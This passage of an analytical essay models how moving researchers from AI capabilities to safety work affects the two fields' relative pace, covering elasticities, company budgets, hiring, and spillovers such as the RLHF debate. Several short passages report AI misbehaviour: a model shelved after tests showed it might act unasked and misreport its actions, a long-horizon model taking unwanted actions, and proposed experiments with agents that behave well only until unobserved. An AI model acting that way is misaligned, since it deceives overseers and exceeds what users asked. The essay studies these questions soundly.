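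A small example shows when the law holds. Ten people are working on a project, and five more join. For three months the newcomers produce nothing, and each takes up half of one colleague's time. After that, all fifteen are equally productive. If the original team had three months of work left, the project now takes three and a half. If it had six months left, the project now takes five and a half. The newcomers speed up the project only if the original team had more than four and a half months of work left and the larger team does not lose too much time to coordination.

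Brooks called his law an outrageous oversimplification, and it applies to a single project with a deadline. Safety research consists of many projects, and a new group working on its own topic adds few meetings for anyone else. His point about training applies better to safety research. Training takes time at the beginning and the benefits come later, so moving people to safety a few months before a dangerous capability arrives could reduce the amount of safety work done before it arrives. Moving them several years ahead would avoid this problem.

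The time a researcher takes from colleagues should count against q. Someone who produces 0.8 of the average output but takes up a fifth of an average colleague's time has a net q of 0.6. Someone with the same output who makes four other people 10 per cent more productive by managing them well has a net q of 1.2.

### Computing power, models and measures of success

People who switch to safety research within an AI company usually keep access to its models and some of its computing power. Those who leave for a university or a non-profit may lose both. They can still do a lot of interpretability research on small models that anyone can download, but they can't test a company's safeguards for an unreleased model without the company's help.

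The base case's elasticity of 0.5 already allows for some shortage of computing power. It is close to the 0.49 that Whitfill and Wu's formula can give, with λ at 0.7, for a field that adds people but no computing power. If funders increased researchers and computing power by 10 per cent each, the full λ of 0.7 would apply, and safety research would speed up by 6.9 per cent instead of 4.9. Giving the 100 movers their share of computing power would then do more for safety than raising their q from 1 to 1.2. But if a project's researchers are already queuing for a fixed number of chips, adding another person mostly makes the queue longer.

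Safety's lack of agreed measures of success also makes newcomers hard to judge. Employers in capabilities research can often tell who has had good ideas from how well models score on tests. The safety employers in the MATS Research interviews want "research taste", the ability to choose promising questions and set priorities without constant guidance, which they find hard to recognise in strangers. Three-month projects are often too short to show whether someone can work well without close supervision, so employers rely heavily on having worked with a candidate or on the word of someone they trust.

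A strong capabilities researcher may therefore spend months proving themselves to people who have never heard of them. Most employers currently want people who can run experiments quickly on an existing research programme, which is what many capabilities researchers do best. But a majority of the technical organisations expect people who can start new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, because they think AI systems will do more of the daily experimental work. When asked, MATS Research said it had not systematically checked how well its similar 2024 report had held up. If the employers are right, a mover whose main strength is running experiments could start with a q above 1 and see it fall, even while getting better at the job.

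## How much does capabilities research slow when someone leaves?

In the base case, capabilities research slows by 0.25 per cent when 100 of its 20,000 researchers leave. This assumes that e_C, the elasticity of its pace with respect to the number of researchers, is 0.5, and that nobody takes over the work of those who leave. Both assumptions probably overstate the loss. AI companies spend more on computing power than on staff, which suggests that their research depends less on the number of people than the base case assumes. A large company may also need only a few weeks to hire 100 new researchers.

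### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked people who had recently published at two leading machine-learning conferences how much less AI capabilities would have progressed over the past decade with half as many researchers of the same quality. The median answer was 25 per cent less. If half the researchers would have made three quarters of the progress, the elasticity is log(0.75)/log(0.5), or about 0.4.

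This is close to the base case, but not quite the same quantity. AI capabilities also improve when companies train larger models on cheaper hardware, whatever researchers discover. If research results had contributed half of the decade's progress, losing a quarter of all progress would mean losing half of the results, and the elasticity for research alone would be 1. However, the effect on overall progress is more useful for predicting when a dangerous capability will arrive. The question also covers ten years, while e_C describes the pace just after people leave. Since a change in pace fades over time when φ is below 1, the immediate loss would have been larger than the average over the decade.

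Other answers in the survey are hard to reconcile with one another. The median respondent expected that halving funding would have reduced progress by 35 per cent, and that halving either the work on training datasets or the progress in algorithms would have reduced it by 50 per cent. The largest reduction, 60 per cent, was for hardware whose cost had fallen by a factor of 5 instead of 20, which is about half as far on a logarithmic scale. If each input contributed separately, halving all of them could reduce progress by only half, yet the reductions for hardware, datasets and algorithms add up to 160 per cent. Respondents may have believed that each input is of little use without the others, or they may not have considered the questions together, since each person answered only some of them.

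Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, repeated the questions in 2023 with researchers from six conferences and journals. Respondents again thought that slower falls in hardware costs would have slowed AI progress the most, and that halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least. But their answers varied widely, and surprisingly many were 0 or 100 per cent. Few people can believe that half the world's AI researchers would have achieved nothing in ten years, so Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents misread the question.

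Question wording clearly affected answers elsewhere in the same survey. Respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but gave the same odds for the automation of every occupation only by 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. Only 15 per cent of the people invited took part. The elasticity of 0.4 therefore summarises rough guesses, though from people who have seen how additional colleagues affect a project.

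### What companies' budgets imply

How companies divide their money gives some evidence of how valuable researchers are. Suppose a company spends $300 million a year on researchers and $700 million on computing power for research. If another million spent on researchers would bring more progress than the last million spent on computing power, the company should move money from computing power to researchers until the last million spent on each brings the same progress.

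At that point, 1 per cent more of both inputs would cost $10 million and raise research effort by 1 per cent. One per cent more researchers would cost $3 million, and because each additional million is equally useful wherever the company spends it, research effort would rise by 0.3 per cent. In general, for a company that gets its research at the lowest cost,

elasticity of research effort with respect to researchers = spending on researchers / total spending on research

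Cunningham and colleagues prove this for any number of inputs. Multiplying the result by λ, the correction for duplicated work, gives e_C.

The leading companies don't publish how much of their research spending goes to researchers, but Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training a model. They also cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. The second estimate covers only computing power, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI spent on computing power compared with people.

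Company accounts give a better idea. The research group Epoch AI has broken down the spending of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. Its figures for Anthropic rely on press reports and do not separate staff from other costs.

| Company and period | Computing power for research | Staff | Staff as a share of the two |
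|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | 25% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | 28% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4,100 million | at most $2,900 million | at most 41% |

These shares probably overstate spending on researchers, because staff costs include salespeople, lawyers and managers. But the computing costs include the final training of released models, which is not research in the sense used here. If final training takes a tenth of the computing power, excluding it raises Z.ai's share only from 28 to 30 per cent.

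If researchers account for 25 to 41 per cent of research effort and λ is between 0.5 and 0.7, e_C would be between about 0.1 and 0.3. If e_C is 0.2, the departure of 100 researchers would slow capabilities research by 0.1 per cent, less than half as much as in the base case. For e_C to be 0.5 when λ is 0.7, researchers would have to account for about 70 per cent of research effort, far more than these budgets suggest.

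The calculation assumes that companies know what their researchers are worth and pay them accordingly. If a company can pay someone less than they contribute, perhaps because they care about its mission or would lose valuable stock by leaving, the spending share understates the loss. It overstates the loss if the company pays a researcher partly to keep them from working for a competitor. And no company knows exactly how much progress another million dollars will buy. Cunningham and colleagues point out that spending shares are still informative in that case, because they reflect what managers believe people and chips are worth.

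The shares may also be falling. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Much of that computing power will serve customers, but if spending on research computing grows faster than pay, researchers' share will shrink. A growing part of the spending on research computing will go to AI systems that do research themselves. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to AI systems that write code had grown 100-fold in six months.

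By the same reasoning, e_S could be larger than e_C. A non-profit that studies small, freely available models might spend 80 per cent of its budget on people. With λ at 0.7, the elasticity of its pace with respect to researchers would be 0.56. The safety team at a large AI company might have a budget more like that of the company's capabilities teams, so the difference between e_S and e_C depends on where safety researchers work.

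### Can computing power replace people?

A budget share gives the effect of losing a few people from a company that has balanced its spending. For larger losses, or for a company that can't adjust its spending quickly, the effect also depends on how easily computing power can replace researchers. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a company increases its computing power per researcher when researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing power. The two are good substitutes if the elasticity is above 1, but if it is near zero, a company needs them in nearly fixed proportions, like drivers and buses.

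Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024. For each company and year, they compared research computing power per employee with the price of labour relative to computing power. Their first model gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means that companies can easily replace people with chips. Their second gives −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that chips can't replace people at all.

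The two models differ in what the company is buying. In the first, it buys units of computing power, which became much cheaper relative to researchers over the decade. Companies shifted their spending towards computing power, as one would expect if they could use it in place of researchers. In the second, the company buys experiments nearly as large as the training of its biggest AI model. These became more expensive relative to researchers, because the biggest AI models grew faster than the price of computing power fell. Companies still spent a larger share on experiments, which suggests that they couldn't use researchers instead.

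Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. That ratio came from a press report about OpenAI in 2024, but a later estimate found that OpenAI used nine times as much computing power on experiments as on final training runs. The error could change their results only if the true ratio varied over time. The problem is worse for the second model, which in effect assumes that each company could run the same number of large experiments every year. The staff figures also include people who do no research, and many of the wages are estimates from job advertisements and salary websites.

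The first result is sensitive to the method, even if the data are accepted. It falls to 1.49 when the calculation starts in 2020, and to 0.89 when the price of computing power is calculated differently. At 0.89, people and chips are no longer good substitutes. The second model gives values near or below zero in every version.

If research needs people and chips in fixed proportions, whether people or chips are scarce matters far more than how many people leave. Suppose each researcher needs 100 chips to do anything useful, and a company has 1,000 researchers but only 80,000 chips. Two hundred researchers are waiting for chips at any time, so up to 200 could leave without slowing the research. If the company instead has 120,000 chips, 20,000 of them are idle, and each departure slows the research by a thousandth.

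The next table shows how much research effort changes when researchers leave, for different elasticities of substitution. In the first three rows, researchers account for 30 per cent of research effort at the start. Computing power stays the same, nobody replaces the researchers who leave, and the figures are not corrected for duplicated work.

| Elasticity of substitution | 100 of 20,000 leave | 2,000 leave | 10,000 leave |
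|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | −0.15% | −3.0% | −16% |
| 1 | −0.15% | −3.1% | −19% |
| 0.1 | −0.15% | −4.2% | −43% |
| 0, people and chips in balance | −0.5% | −10% | −50% |
| 0, a fifth more people than the chips can occupy | none | none | −40% |

When 100 people leave, the elasticity of substitution hardly matters unless it is exactly zero, so the difference between the two models matters little for ordinary career moves. It would matter a great deal if half the field left, the case covered by the AI Impacts survey.

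Strictly fixed proportions are unlikely to last within a company. If its chips were idle, it would hire more people, and if its researchers were always waiting, it would buy more chips or stop hiring. But chips may be harder to obtain than researchers, because new data centres take a long time to build. For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, the research organisation Forethought interviewed AI researchers, who expected computing power for experiments to be a bottleneck if AI systems took over the thinking. They also believed that more thinking could get considerably more out of the same chips, by designing better experiments, running smaller ones, or concentrating on improvements that need no large experiments.

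How far small experiments can replace large ones depends on the kind of discovery. Layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network within a stable range, sped up the training of the much smaller networks of 2016, and developers still use it. Epoch AI classes it as independent of computing power, since a researcher with a few chips could have shown that it worked. Other improvements help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms for the main stage of training cut its computing needs by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models, but only 1.5 a year for small ones. The difference might mean that large experiments are essential, or it may have arisen because companies have been planning ever larger models and looked for improvements that suit them. In that case, they might have found other improvements if their chips had been limited.

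The history of the field is also evidence that research doesn't require people and raw computing power in fixed proportions. Computing power per researcher has grown enormously since 2014, and most of that increase would have been wasted if each researcher could use only a fixed amount. This argument is weaker against the second model, because the number of large experiments per researcher has changed much less than the number of chips per researcher.

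AI companies could measure the effect much better than outsiders can. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen numbers of researchers and amounts of computing power. More easily, companies could ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many people, twice as much computing power, or both, which the same researchers also suggest. Until a company publishes such results, an e_C of 0.2 to 0.4 seems a reasonable guess. The lower value comes from budgets and the higher one from the survey, and the estimates of substitution are too uncertain to rule out either.

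### Who fills the vacancy?

All these figures assume that nobody replaces the people who leave, which is hard to believe given how fast the leading companies have been growing. The Information, a technology news site, reported that within one year Anthropic grew from 85 people to 300, and that OpenAI grew from 375 in February to 770. More recently, Cunningham and colleagues cite data showing that staff at the leading companies doubled or tripled each year between 2023 and 2025.

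Estimates of staff growth vary by source. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* calculates, mainly from market research, that staff grew by a factor of 2 a year at OpenAI, 2.4 at Anthropic and 1.4 at DeepMind. Epoch AI's head counts, collected from the press, are often lower. They give a yearly growth factor of 1.7 for OpenAI and 3 for Anthropic.

A company with 5,000 staff that doubles in a year adds about 96 people a week, so it would take about a week to replace 100 people who left. If it grew by a factor of 1.4 instead, it would take two and a half weeks. However, many of the new people don't do research. Epoch AI found that within a year, the share of open positions in sales and related work rose from 17 to 31 per cent at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 per cent at OpenAI. If only a quarter of new staff are researchers, the company that doubles needs about a month to hire 100 researchers.

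Fast hiring doesn't prove that a company replaces the people who leave, because it might have hired the same new people anyway. Suppose a company with 5,000 staff plans to have 10,000 by the end of the year, and 100 people leave. If it can find enough good candidates, it hires 5,100 people instead of 5,000 and still reaches 10,000, so the replacement rate, r, is close to 1. But if it was already hiring every suitable person it could find, it ends the year with 9,900 staff, and r is close to zero even though the company has grown by 98 per cent.

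Even if a company does not replace the people who leave, their loss matters less as the company grows. One hundred people are 2 per cent of a company of 5,000, 1 per cent once it has doubled and 0.25 per cent after two more doublings. A company whose staff doubles every year would be only ten or eleven days behind even if it stayed 2 per cent smaller than it would otherwise have been.

A lack of money is unlikely to stop a company from replacing a researcher who leaves. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion. A company can also make up part of the loss without hiring, by buying chips. If it has balanced its budget as described above, spending its least valuable researcher's salary on chips would buy roughly as much progress, so that researcher's departure would barely slow it. This works only if chips can replace people and the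 company can buy more of them. When chips are scarce everywhere, its purchases may leave fewer for another AI company.

When a company replaces a researcher who leaves by hiring from another AI company, the field as a whole stays one person short. OpenAI may fill a vacancy with someone from Anthropic, which may then hire from Google. The field regains that person only when someone enters from outside, such as a physicist, software engineer or new graduate who would otherwise have done something else. For relative pace, r has to count only these entrants and any additional work by colleagues.

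### Pay and the supply of researchers

When people leave the field, companies compete for those who remain, and pay rises. Higher pay attracts outsiders, but it also makes companies give up on filling some positions. Let s be the percentage by which the supply of capabilities researchers rises when pay rises by 1 per cent, and d the percentage by which the number of researchers that companies want to employ falls. The share of the leavers whom the field replaces is then

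r = s / (s + d)

If s and d are both 1, the field replaces half of the people who left. If supply hardly responds to pay, with s at 0.2 and d at 1, it replaces a sixth. If outsiders are plentiful and companies cut hiring only modestly when pay rises, with s at 3 and d at 0.5, it replaces six out of seven.

The value of d depends partly on how easily a company can use chips instead of people. If it can do so easily, it will respond to higher pay for researchers by buying chips, so it will hire fewer replacements but also lose less research. A company that can't do without people will pay far more to replace them. Companies therefore have the strongest reason to fill a vacancy when leaving it empty would slow research the most.

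Evidence on how much research slows when someone leaves comes mostly from other sciences. Austan Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used American survey data to study how increases in government research spending affected the pay of scientists and engineers. Most research spending is pay, and training a scientist takes years, so a government that suddenly wants more research has to compete for existing scientists. Goolsbee found that pay rose significantly, especially among physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work was closely tied to defence. He concluded that estimates that ignore this may overstate the effectiveness of research subsidies by 30 to 50 per cent. Pay also rose at companies that received no government money, so they could afford less research.

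If AI researchers are as scarce as those physicists were, r is low, because companies that try to replace leavers mostly raise one another's costs. The argument that each move helps twice would then be stronger than the hiring figures suggest. But the number of people at the leading AI companies could hardly have doubled or tripled each year if the supply had been nearly fixed. These companies hire from around the world and from several professions, and a good software engineer can become useful on many projects within months, without a doctorate. Some of their growth has come from hiring people who already worked on AI at universities or other companies, which adds no one to the field, so the supply of researchers to the field must respond less to demand than the supply to any one company.

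David Popp and Richard Newell (2012) studied a related question in *Where does energy R&D come from?*: whether more energy research means less research on other things. Across industries, they found no sign that growth in energy research drew resources away from industries that did no energy research. Within companies, more patents on alternative energy went together with fewer patents on other subjects. The evidence suggested this was because the companies had moved their effort towards whatever had become more profitable, not because they lacked the money to do both.

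For AI, this suggests that a company can enlarge its safety team without shrinking its capabilities teams to pay for it. It might still shrink them if customers or regulators made safety more valuable to the company than further capabilities. However, the comparison between industries could miss some of what Goolsbee found. If energy companies attract scientists and salaries rise across all industries, the other industries may spend as much on research as before but employ fewer researchers.

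### People who are hard to replace

The supply of experienced researchers is much less flexible than the supply of beginners. A company can find many people who can improve part of its training software, but few who have run the training of a leading model or can tell early which research direction will fail. For these few, s is close to zero in the short run, because the company can replace one only by hiring from a competitor or waiting for someone less experienced to learn. The evidence on star scientists showed that outsiders can eventually make up for the loss of even a very productive person, but that this may take years.

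The time horizon matters for ordinary positions too. Suppose a position stays empty for three months. The new person then takes six months to learn the work, averaging half their eventual output during that time, and ends up 95 per cent as productive as the person who left. The company recovers 48 per cent of the lost work in the first year, 79 per cent over three years and 90 per cent over ten. The right value of r is therefore lower for someone who expects dangerous capabilities soon.

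A team also loses less when the people who stay know what the leaver knew. Much of the knowledge in capabilities research is about unpublished failures, such as a change that looked good in small experiments but ruined a large training run. If one of the eight people who know about such a failure leaves, the other seven can teach a replacement, but if all eight leave, the company may have to repeat the mistake to learn from it. Losing a hundred people from a hundred different teams would therefore probably slow research less than losing a few whole teams with a hundred people in total, even if everyone were equally good at their jobs.

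An engineer who moves from one AI company to a competitor takes what they know to another capabilities team, which may speed up the field as a whole. Capabilities research loses this benefit when the engineer moves to a safety organisation instead, so the total loss could be larger than a head count suggests.

The next table gives the delay to five years of capabilities work when 100 average researchers leave the field of 20,000 and contribute nothing further to it. It varies both e_C and r because both are uncertain.

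| e_C | Nobody replaced (r = 0) | Half the work recovered (r = 0.5) | Nine tenths recovered (r = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.8 days | 0.9 days | 4 hours |
| 0.4 | 3.7 days | 1.8 days | 9 hours |
| 0.7 | 6.4 days | 3.2 days | 15 hours |

For ordinary researchers, r is probably above 0.5 over several years, because companies hire quickly and have a lot of money. With e_C between 0.2 and 0.4, the delay is then less than two days. For the few people nobody can replace, r might be close to zero for a year or two. If 100 such people left, each did the work of ten average researchers, and e_C were 0.3, the delay would be about four weeks.

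The effect would be different again if 2,000 of the 20,000 researchers left at once. That is about three and a half months of hiring for a field that grows by 35 per cent a year, roughly the rate one commenter on McAleese's analysis estimated. But companies would all be looking for replacements at the same time, pay would rise sharply, and fewer experienced people would remain to train the newcomers. With λ at 0.7, capabilities research would at first slow by about 2 per cent if chips can replace people, and by 7 per cent if they can't and people are the scarce input.

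## Does safety research also speed up capabilities?

The delay calculations so far assume that people who leave capabilities research stop contributing to it. But their safety research may still make AI systems more capable. A safety method can make products more useful, which brings in customers and money. Safety research can reveal how models work, which helps engineers improve them. It can also remove an obstacle to a model's training or release. The spillover, k, is the total of these effects per mover, measured in average capabilities researchers.

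### How large a spillover would cancel the benefit?

Suppose employers fill every vacancy, so that r is 1. Capabilities research then loses nothing when people leave, and it gains whatever their safety work contributes. In the formula for relative pace, this outweighs the gain to safety only if

k > q · (e_S / e_C) · (L_C / L_S)

In the base case, q is 1, the two elasticities are equal and there are 20 capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, so k would have to exceed 20. The threshold falls to 12 if q is 0.6, and to 5 if the capabilities field has only 5,000 people. It rises to 50 if e_C is 0.2, as AI companies' budgets suggest, because additional help then speeds up capabilities less.

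The arrival date of a dangerous capability is much more sensitive to spillovers. The capability arrives sooner whenever k is greater than 1 − r, so if employers fill every vacancy, any spillover brings the date forward. The next table shows the effect of moving 100 people in that case, if the capability would otherwise arrive in five years. The last column gives the additional safety work in days at the old pace.

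| k | Capabilities pace | Relative pace | Danger arrives | Additional safety work by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no change | +4.9% | on the same date | 89 days |
| 1 | +0.25% | +4.6% | 5 days sooner | 84 days |
| 5 | +1.2% | +3.6% | 22 days sooner | 66 days |
| 20 | +4.9% | no change | 85 days sooner | none |

With k at 5, safety researchers get more done before the danger arrives, but it arrives 22 days sooner. That is a bad trade-off for someone who mainly wants governments to have more time, even though k is far below 20.

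### The dispute over human feedback

The best-known argument about spillovers concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's choices between answers guide a model's training. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano defended his work on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions and train it to act in ways they would rate highly. He expected this to fail eventually, because people can't reliably judge what very capable systems do, and he wanted researchers to work on remedies such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge. But before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought human judgements were too expensive to train on, so they weren't interested in what might go wrong later. He thought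 a working version would give them real failures to study.

Christiano also argued that the method had done little to advance capabilities. Training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, he wrote, and companies would have adopted human feedback anyway once it mattered commercially. Safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, so they probably cause only a small part of its progress. In a footnote he added later, he guessed that his work on human feedback and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent between 2017 and 2020, and had brought powerful AI a few days closer.

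Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected in the comments on Christiano's essay that human feedback was the main difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as another $10 billion of investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano at first found this unreasonable. But Habryka was counting all investment in AI, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023, and Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised that total by 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought very powerful AI one to four weeks closer. Habryka, who thought the money ChatGPT attracted would go more directly towards such AI than most investment does, estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

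These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka attributed at least half of its effect to human feedback. Christiano thought that a chatbot trained on good example conversations would have had much the same effect, because people were surprised by how far language models had come since GPT-3, and ChatGPT was the first easy way to see this.

The evidence on this point is weak. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate highly rated answers. It used full reinforcement learning for the successor, text-davinci-003, which it released a few days before ChatGPT. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. Another commenter found ChatGPT clearly better at conversation than the older model, but OpenAI may have changed more than the training method. Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot, which he called economically unviable. Outsiders suspected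 Microsoft had trained it without reinforcement learning. Others replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, since older models that also lacked reinforcement learning did not repeat themselves as it did. Average quality may also be the wrong test, because a large company cares a great deal about rare answers that embarrass it.

Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about how soon someone else would have developed the method. Christiano was sure someone would have, and he named John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, as a person who would have developed it or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman was himself motivated by safety and might have held back if others had warned him. He added that the only other capabilities company to set up human feedback was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. DeepMind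 had in fact described a chatbot that used the method two months before ChatGPT, but one of the researchers behind it, Geoffrey Irving, had started the work on language models at OpenAI. So the record up to 2022 can't show how long people with no connection to the original group would have taken.

One commenter argued that if others would have done the work anyway, it hadn't helped safety either. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters, and that this is the main effect of most work in science. An early discovery gives both fields a head start until someone else would have made it, so the effect on their relative pace depends on what each field does with that time. Christiano conceded to his critics that he had expected debate and similar methods to start working on a smaller version of GPT-3, but they needed models about 100 times larger. Safety researchers could therefore have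 waited for others to develop human feedback and worked in the meantime on methods suited to small models.

### Does an early discovery do growing harm?

*Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* (2023), an essay by staff of the AI company Conjecture, argues that even a slightly earlier discovery can do great harm because progress compounds. A commenter who had worked on alignment at DeepMind replied that this is false if capabilities grow exponentially, as the essay assumes. Suppose capabilities grow by 20 per cent a year, and a discovery adds 1 per cent to them. The field then reaches each later level of capability 20 days sooner than it would have. The absolute gap widens every year, but the lead remains 20 days.

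If the field is growing, the lead shrinks. With λ at 0.5 and 35 per cent more researchers every year, a 20-day lead falls to nine days after five years. The harm from an early discovery grows only if the discovery attracts people and money that would otherwise have stayed away. Habryka believes ChatGPT did this, so this objection weakens his argument less than the essay's.

### What the guesses imply for k

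Christiano's estimate of his own effect implies a very large k. With an elasticity of 0.5, speeding up a field of 20,000 people by 0.3 per cent takes 120 additional researchers, or 30 if the field had only 5,000 people at the time. Both numbers are above the threshold of 20, but that threshold applies to someone with average output in safety and rises in proportion to q. The safety field was also much smaller then, so each safety researcher affected its pace more. Part of his effect came from training language models, which Christiano considers a better reason to criticise safety-minded researchers than human feedback.

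The average for the whole safety field is much lower. If ChatGPT brought powerful AI 12 weeks closer, the middle of Habryka's range, and human feedback accounts for half of that, then human feedback brought it six weeks closer. In the base case, 4,600 average capabilities researchers would need a year to do the same. McAleese estimated in 2022 that the safety field had 400 people. If it had grown to that size by about a fifth a year, it would have done roughly 2,000 researcher-years of work by then. If human feedback was the field's only contribution to capabilities, k averaged about 2.3. With the middle of Christiano's range for ChatGPT instead, and the same share for human feedback, the average is about 0.5.

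Both averages would be lower if the capabilities field were smaller, and higher if other safety work also helped capabilities. They rest on two people's guesses, but they are so far below 20 that safety research would probably have gained on capabilities even if Habryka is right. They are also high enough to bring the arrival date forward if employers recover 90 per cent of the work lost when researchers leave. Someone who moves to safety now will probably have a k below the historical average unless their work is unusually useful commercially, because few safety methods have changed AI products as much as human feedback did.

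### Learning how models work

Safety research can also help capabilities without producing anything a company would sell. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. Later that year, the designers of H3, an alternative to the transformer, used a test based on induction heads to find out what earlier alternatives lacked. H3 didn't replace the transformer, so the contribution to capabilities was probably small, but this is how critics of such safety research expect its results to be used.

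A simple observation about models can be valuable. According to *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, people around the text game AI Dungeon knew for years that language models do better when prompted to write out their reasoning. Once this became widely known, companies began training models to do it. The essay concludes that the delay in spreading this knowledge drastically slowed progress, though the commenter from DeepMind asked what evidence there was for that.

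Some safety experiments require researchers to create the dangerous behaviour they want to prevent. Christiano recommended making small-scale examples, such as an agent that behaves well only until it can get away with misbehaving. A commenter on his essay objected that an agent similar enough to a dangerous one to be informative must share some of its abilities, so building it could directly advance capabilities. This objection is stronger against experiments that require a new ability than against those that bring out a tendency in an existing model.

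Test results don't always distinguish progress in safety from progress in capabilities. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general knowledge and reasoning, and with the computing power used in training. Companies can therefore present an ordinary gain in capabilities as progress on safety. The paper proposed defining safety research by goals measurable separately from general capabilities.

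The finding that more capable models score better on safety benchmarks doesn't show that safety work makes models more capable, so it isn't evidence of a large k. But it does affect how to count movers. A person who joins a safety team and spends the time raising those scores may still be doing capabilities research, with a q near 0 and a k near 1.

More recent experience with AI agents shows that safety doesn't always improve with capability. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on hard problems for a long time. This persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and the company's existing tests had not caught these kinds of failures. A benchmark whose scores rise with capability would be a poor guide to this sort of problem.

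### When a release waits for safety

OpenAI stopped its staff from using that model. It then wrote new tests, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring before restoring limited access. This safety work removed an obstacle to using a more capable model. Such obstacles became more common during 2026.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer. It also put its largest planned run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026), tests had shown that the model might do things users had not asked for and then misreport them. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security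 concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". In November OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, and acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

If a model is ready in month 10 but the company won't release it until its safeguards are ready in month 12, additional safety researchers who finish the safeguards in month 11 bring the release forward by a month. They would not change the date if the safeguards were already going to be ready in month 8, or if the company were willing to release the model without safeguards.

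The spillover could be very large when training is paused until safeguards are ready. Suppose 100 safety researchers work for a year on safeguards that let the leading company resume training two weeks sooner, and that the whole field's progress depends on that company. Their work would bring the next level of capability forward by the same amount as a year of work by 1,500 average capabilities researchers, so k would be about 15. The true figure should be lower because other companies would keep training during the pause, but it could still be many times the historical average.

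Other safety work slows capabilities down, so its k is negative. The tests that found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra delayed a release. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the AI activity it covers, so with a fixed number of chips, the company would have to cut that activity by about a sixth. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Such a requirement slows capabilities at first, but researchers who later make it easier to meet will speed capabilities up. A person who moves to safety might therefore delay a model's release by testing it or bring the release forward by fixing the faults that tests find.

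Speeding up a release through safety research is less worrying than speeding it up by other means, because the model comes out with its safeguards. It can still be harmful if the company accepts more risk than the public would. Suppose a company will release a model only if the company estimates the chance of a disaster at below 2 per cent, and safety research reduces that chance from 3 per cent to 1.9 per cent. The company then releases a model it would have held back, exposing the public to a 1.9 per cent risk instead of none. The research still does good overall if the company, or a less careful competitor, would soon have released a similar model anyway.

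### Help from capabilities to safety

Capabilities research helps safety too. OpenAI expects its models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. Christiano believes most of the effective safety work will happen once researchers have systems close to posing a real risk. The long wait for debate, a safety technique, to work is an example.

When capabilities research also helps safety, moving researchers to safety raises its pace by less. Suppose capabilities research as a whole does as much for safety as the 1,000 safety researchers do, so that each capabilities researcher contributes a twentieth as much to safety as a safety researcher. If 100 people move and nobody replaces them, safety gains the work of 95 people instead of 100. The larger effect is that safety research starts with the equivalent of 2,000 people instead of 1,000, so its pace rises by only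 2.3 per cent instead of 4.9.

Christiano used a related argument to defend making models more useful. Without human feedback, he thought, people would have underestimated language models for longer, and progress would have been slower at first but faster and more abrupt later. He would rather the world reached transformative AI when a training run cost $10 billion than when it cost $1 billion, because companies could not then increase their spending as suddenly. The Conjecture essay replies that revealing what existing models can do amounts to discovering new capabilities, and that nobody knows which ones are safe. Christiano's argument holds only if others would have revealed the same abilities later anyway and revealing them early doesn't attract much additional investment. ChatGPT is evidence against the second condition because it attracted a lot of investment.

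### Judging projects by their spillovers

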